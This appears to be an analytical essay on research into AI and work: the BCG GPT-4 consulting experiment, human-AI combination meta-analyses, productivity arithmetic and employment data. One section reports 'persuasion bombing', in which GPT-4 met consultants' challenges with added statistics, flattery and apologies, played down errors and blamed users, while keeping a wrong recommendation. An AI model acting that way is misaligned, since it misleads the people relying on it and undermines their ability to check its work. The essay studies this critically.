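Consultants with GPT-4 had time to reread the interviews, so lack of time can't explain the errors. They finished 18% sooner than the control group, or 30% sooner if they had taken the course, and on average they left about half of the hour unused.

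Their notes also read better. BCG consultants who had not taken part and business students graded the clarity, persuasiveness and coherence of the reasoning without being told the right answer. Compared with the control group, scores were 25% higher for consultants who used GPT-4 after taking the course and 18% higher for those who used it without the course. Wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while correct notes written without it averaged 5.95. The estimate for wrong notes is rough, because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, and people who make mistakes on their own may differ from those GPT-4 misled. Still, a chief executive who judged the advice by the quality of the argument would often have picked the wrong note.

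### How far the results support a jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, because the boundary doesn't match how hard the tasks look to people. Language models of the time could produce ideas easily but fail at basic arithmetic. So a consultant who gets excellent help from AI on one step of a project can't conclude that it will do the next step well, even if that step looks no harder.

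The experiment provides little evidence about the shape of such a boundary. It contained only one task outside the frontier, the clothing case, and the researchers had revised and pretested it until it fell there, so GPT-4's failure was part of the design. They had also pretested the shoe assignment to confirm that GPT-4 did it well. The researchers discovered how people responded to the failure. Most consultants could solve the clothing case unaided, but access to a wrong answer misled many of them.

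The two assignments differed in kind as well as in their place on the frontier. One called for invention, which graders scored by judgement, and the other had a single right answer. The claim that they were about equally hard rests on their designers' intentions. Earlier research, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, found that AI helps more with creating content than with making decisions, so a simple boundary between those two kinds of work would also fit the results. Two assignments are too few to distinguish that boundary from a jagged one.

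Before the experiment, the researchers registered its structure, groups, outcome measures and main analyses, but not the idea of a frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The frontier is therefore an interpretation of the results, not a prediction that they confirmed. This doesn't undermine the measured drop in correct answers, which is too large to put down to chance.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that having a single outside task is a limitation, but argue that even one such task can do disproportionate damage if people rely too heavily on AI. They consider the tasks realistic because 11 senior BCG executives confirmed that the skills involved matter in hiring and promotion. They defend the subjective grading by saying that BCG assesses written work in much the same way. They also warn that the results may not carry over to jobs that reward speed, such as customer service with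 targets for call times.

The most persuasive evidence that GPT-4's abilities are jagged comes from within the clothing case. Consultants using GPT-4 wrote more convincingly but chose the right brand less often, even though they did both in the same hour and for the same note. The frontier between what GPT-4 does well and what it does badly is harder to see within a single piece of work than between whole assignments, and the better writing may have helped to hide the error in the analysis.

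In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues admit that it was difficult to design a task on which consultants would consistently beat GPT-4. That suggests such tasks were fairly rare, at least among short exercises that come with all the necessary documents. The boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly has moved since GPT-4.

### How consultants used GPT-4, and what happened when they checked it

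In 2023 the researchers linked the wrong answers to consultants who adopted GPT-4's output blindly and questioned it less. Their later paper on the same participants, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), complicates this explanation. It describes how the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the clothing case worked on it.

About 60% of the consultants were "cyborgs", who worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the problem into steps, gave GPT-4 a role, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its own work. Another 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining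 27% were "self-automators", who handed over the whole task in one or two prompts. Of these, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive notes, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Blind copying can't explain all the errors. Roughly 85 of the 244 consultants got the case wrong, but only about 66 of the 244 were self-automators, so at least about 19 errors came from people who engaged with GPT-4 more closely. Candelon and colleagues report that cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and then accepted it because GPT-4 justified it so confidently.

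Nobody has shown that telling a cyborg to work like a centaur would produce the same accuracy. The consultants chose their own styles, and those who already saw how to solve the case had less reason to hand over the analysis. There were also only about 34 centaurs. The claims about learning are weaker still. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that the researchers found centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs got better at using AI, and self-automators did neither. An assignment of an hour at most can't show whether any of those gains lasted.

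A second paper focuses on 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the clothing case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes what happened when they asked for clarification or disagreed. GPT-4 typically responded at first by adding statistics and other material to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but usually repeated the same conclusion. When asked further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some replies played down errors, and others blamed the consultant for not supplying data.

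The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The name describes how the replies were worded and how they affected the reader, and doesn't imply that GPT-4 was trying to win the argument. It also matters whether the original answer was right, since a good adviser should stand by a correct recommendation when a client objects. A checking method is useful if it makes the model back down more readily when it is wrong than when it is right.

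Downes, a critic of the persuasion study, objects that it used the GPT-4 of 2023 and doubts that the case had a correct answer. The first objection limits what we can conclude from the study about current models. The second is less convincing because 84.5% of the consultants working without AI independently chose the same brand out of three, which would be unlikely if the documents left the question open.

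The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat or having a separate AI system criticise the output. In the clothing case, checking the facts would have meant going back to the interviews. A consultant who reread the notes had a chance of finding the crucial detail, while one who asked GPT-4 to justify its choice got another reading from the model that had missed it.

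## Do the results show that AI augments workers?

People who cite the three studies as evidence that AI augments workers may mean that people do better with AI than without it, that people with AI do better than AI alone, or that employers will want as many people as before. The studies tested some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | Writing | Customer support | Consulting |
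|---|---|---|---|
| People do better with AI than without it | Yes | Yes on average, but not the best agents | Yes on the shoe launch, no on the clothing case |
| People with AI do better than AI alone | No difference that graders could detect | Not tested | Apparently yes on the clothing case, which GPT-4 got wrong in pretests |
| Employers will want as many people | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

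The support study followed real employees for months, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired.

Like the clothing case, the Alibaba experiment includes an exception to the claim that people do better with AI. Using the assistant made the lowest-rated fifth of agents reply about 12% faster but the highest-rated fifth about 9% slower, according to Ni and colleagues.

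### What people add to the AI's work

An employer who could use the AI alone needs to know what a person would add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

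Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

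The clothing case is an exception to this pattern. Consultants were much better at it than GPT-4, yet they did worse with GPT-4 than without it. Skill at a task may protect workers less when the AI argues convincingly for a wrong answer.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, and about 85% of the results concerned choices between fixed options. On open-ended work such as writing, people with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than either people or AI alone, whichever did better, but there were only 34 such results and the difference could be due to chance. Generative AI might therefore combine better with people than the older kinds did.

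So far, AI has not, on average, augmented workers in the sense of helping them outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, included a measurement of AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

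Comparing people who use AI with the better of the two alone is also a demanding test. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability, and an employer may not know beforehand which to choose. This could account for some of the shortfall, though probably not most of it where the AI is far ahead.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared people working with AI to AI working alone on professional tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited on Prolific, worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used. The weakest models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people improved on their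 output. The strongest models scored roughly 5 to 6 alone, well above the people using them.

Merali concludes that participants made good drafts worse, but the averages don't quite show that, because the group with AI included anyone who barely used it or gave it poor instructions. Participants also had little reason to aim for a 6, since any grade of 5 or more earned the full bonus. Still, an employer who cared only about the grade would have done better to use the strongest models alone.

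The AI-alone comparison left out tasks that required other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI helped people much less with those tasks, raising their earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. The $0.34 increase could be due to chance. Merali notes that the models in the experiment had far less access to tools than AI companies were already offering.

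Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation even when the AI scores higher alone, and then the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. They also argue for better ways of combining people and AI, such as giving each the parts of a task it does best. In their 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work this way had better results, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

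### How demand affects the number of jobs

Suppose AI multiplies output per hour by A. If labour is the only cost and the employer passes on all the savings, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. When e is 2, for example, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. Sales grow by a factor of Aᵉ, but each hour of work now produces A times as much, so the hours needed change by a factor of:

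Aᵉ ÷ A = Aᵉ⁻¹

In the support study, output per hour rose by 15.2%, so A is 1.152.

| Price elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −13% |
| 1 | +15% | None |
| 2 | +33% | +15% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer worker-hours, which is the case where e is 0. Their figure may be 12% rather than 13% because it was carried over from their working paper, where the 14% gain implies a saving of 12%.

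Demand has a larger effect on hours worked when the productivity gain is larger. In the writing study, output per hour rose by nearly 60%. By the same formula, hours would fall by 37% if demand didn't respond and rise by 59% if e were 2.

The formula gives an optimistic result for workers because it assumes that the whole saving reaches the customer. If labour were only half the cost of support, the price would fall by less than 7%, and e would have to be about 2 to keep hours level. If the employer kept the savings as profit, the price wouldn't fall.

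Customers often don't pay for each support chat, so their demand may depend on how long they have to wait. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some people avoid contacting support because it is slow and poor, and that better service could bring them back. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could grow enormously if it became cheaper, but are less sure about advertising and other communication. They add that customers may value a message less once it no longer shows that somebody took the trouble to write it.

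Wages could fall even if the number of jobs doesn't. Noy and Zhang give the example of a programmer who works with AI. If only an expert can check the AI's code, experts remain scarce and their pay could rise. If someone with basic knowledge can check it, many more people can compete for the job, and pay could fall even though each of them produces more. There is a hint of the second outcome in the support study. New agents with the assistant reached a level of performance in two months that otherwise took eight to ten, and experience is worth less to an employer when workers can acquire it quickly.

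Support agents may have earned more at first. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the AI assistant had probably raised bonuses, which depended on speed and on the share of problems solved. But they warned that firms commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them.

### From two studies to the whole economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used results from the writing and support studies to estimate AI's effect on the American economy. He concluded that it would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025.

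The estimate multiplies four numbers. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and firms would profit from using it on only some of these (the 0.66% implies about a fifth). Where they did use it, they would save 27% of labour costs. The last number, 0.57, is labour's share of costs, as Merali explains. Saving 27% on labour saves only about 15% of the total, because the other 43% goes on equipment and other capital. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, mistakenly describe 0.57 as the share of jobs exposed to AI.

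The 27% matches the average of the writing study's 40% and the 14% in the support study's working paper. The 40% is time saved and the 14% is extra output, but converting both to time saved only lowers the average to 26%. The bigger weakness is that the figure uses two kinds of work to represent a fifth of the tasks in the economy. Noy and Zhang also chose writing tasks that suited ChatGPT and required no fact-checking.

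Coupé and Wu combined more than 1,000 estimates from 45 papers. Their preferred estimate of the average productivity gain is 17%, and using it would lower Acemoglu's ceiling to about 0.4%. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published. One standard correction for this reduces the average to 7.4%, while another leaves it at 17%. The average also combines gains in speed with gains in quality, and a better report doesn't necessarily save money.

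Other forecasts are higher. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses Acemoglu's framework. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the Penn Wharton forecast assumes savings of about 25% from current tools, which could rise to 40% as the tools improve.

Merali redoes the calculation with newer models and expected improvements, and gets a 20% rise in productivity over a decade. But Merali enters a 175% increase in output per worker where the formula uses the share of costs saved, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% increase in output per worker cuts the cost per task by 64%, and using that figure lowers the result to about 7%. Most of the remaining gap with Acemoglu comes from Merali's assumption that AI will be profitable on every task it can affect.

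### Employment since ChatGPT

The most prominent evidence of lost jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used them to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it.

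The August 2026 version, which uses data through June 2026, estimates that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had followed the trend for young people in less exposed ones. Older, more experienced workers have not fallen behind in this way, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Higher productivity for a group of workers doesn't guarantee more demand for them. New agents gained most from AI in the support study and experienced agents gained almost nothing, yet customer service is one of the occupations in which employment of young workers has fallen. A firm whose recruits become productive sooner may need fewer of them, and a firm that automates simple tasks may have less work for beginners.

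It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), in *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), notes that hiring of young people in exposed occupations weakened around 2022, when AI could do much less. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two papers cited by SIEPR, one by Iscenko and Curto Millet and the other by Frank and colleagues, found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train.

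When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen added controls for such causes in response, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT hurt young workers as soon as it appeared, but it makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline, since by then the models were better and more firms were using them.

Unemployment figures look less worrying. SIEPR found that unemployment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. However, figures sorted by occupation can miss graduates who are struggling to find their first job, because they have no previous occupation.

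Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This and the payroll results could both be right, because someone who can't find a customer service job and works in a restaurant instead widens the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed.

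Danish records show little effect on jobs so far. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked data on workers' use of AI to their employers. SIEPR reports that AI had changed workers' tasks and use of time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the economic effects in that study at less than 1%. Task-level gains can evidently take a long time to affect pay or staffing, and may never do so.

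### When AI works without an agent

All three studies tested AI as an assistant. The support tool could not have replaced the agents, who used fewer than half of its suggestions and often received no suggestion at all. A system that answers customers on its own could have a very different effect on employment, even if it were built on the same technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI handled 30% of problems alone and helped agents with the rest as much as it did in the study. Agents would then spend 39% fewer hours on the same number of problems, compared with 13% fewer when AI only assists. The saving would be smaller if the AI took the quick problems and left the slow ones to people. Extra demand would also protect fewer jobs, because the AI could handle much of it. If new agents learn the work from simple chats, the firm would need another way to train them.

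Researchers could test whether a company still needs human support agents by randomly assigning similar customer problems to an agent, an agent with AI, or AI alone. They would have to measure how many customers came back with the same problem as well as how quickly each chat ended.

Optimists expect people to keep doing an important part of the work. Noy and Zhang suspect that AI will complement people more in longer, vaguer tasks than it did in their experiment. According to SIEPR, those who see AI as a "normal technology" point out that earlier technologies destroyed some occupations while total employment grew.

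Sceptics doubt that people will keep their part in the work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that firms might respond to more productive beginners either by hiring more of them or by developing AI that replaces them.
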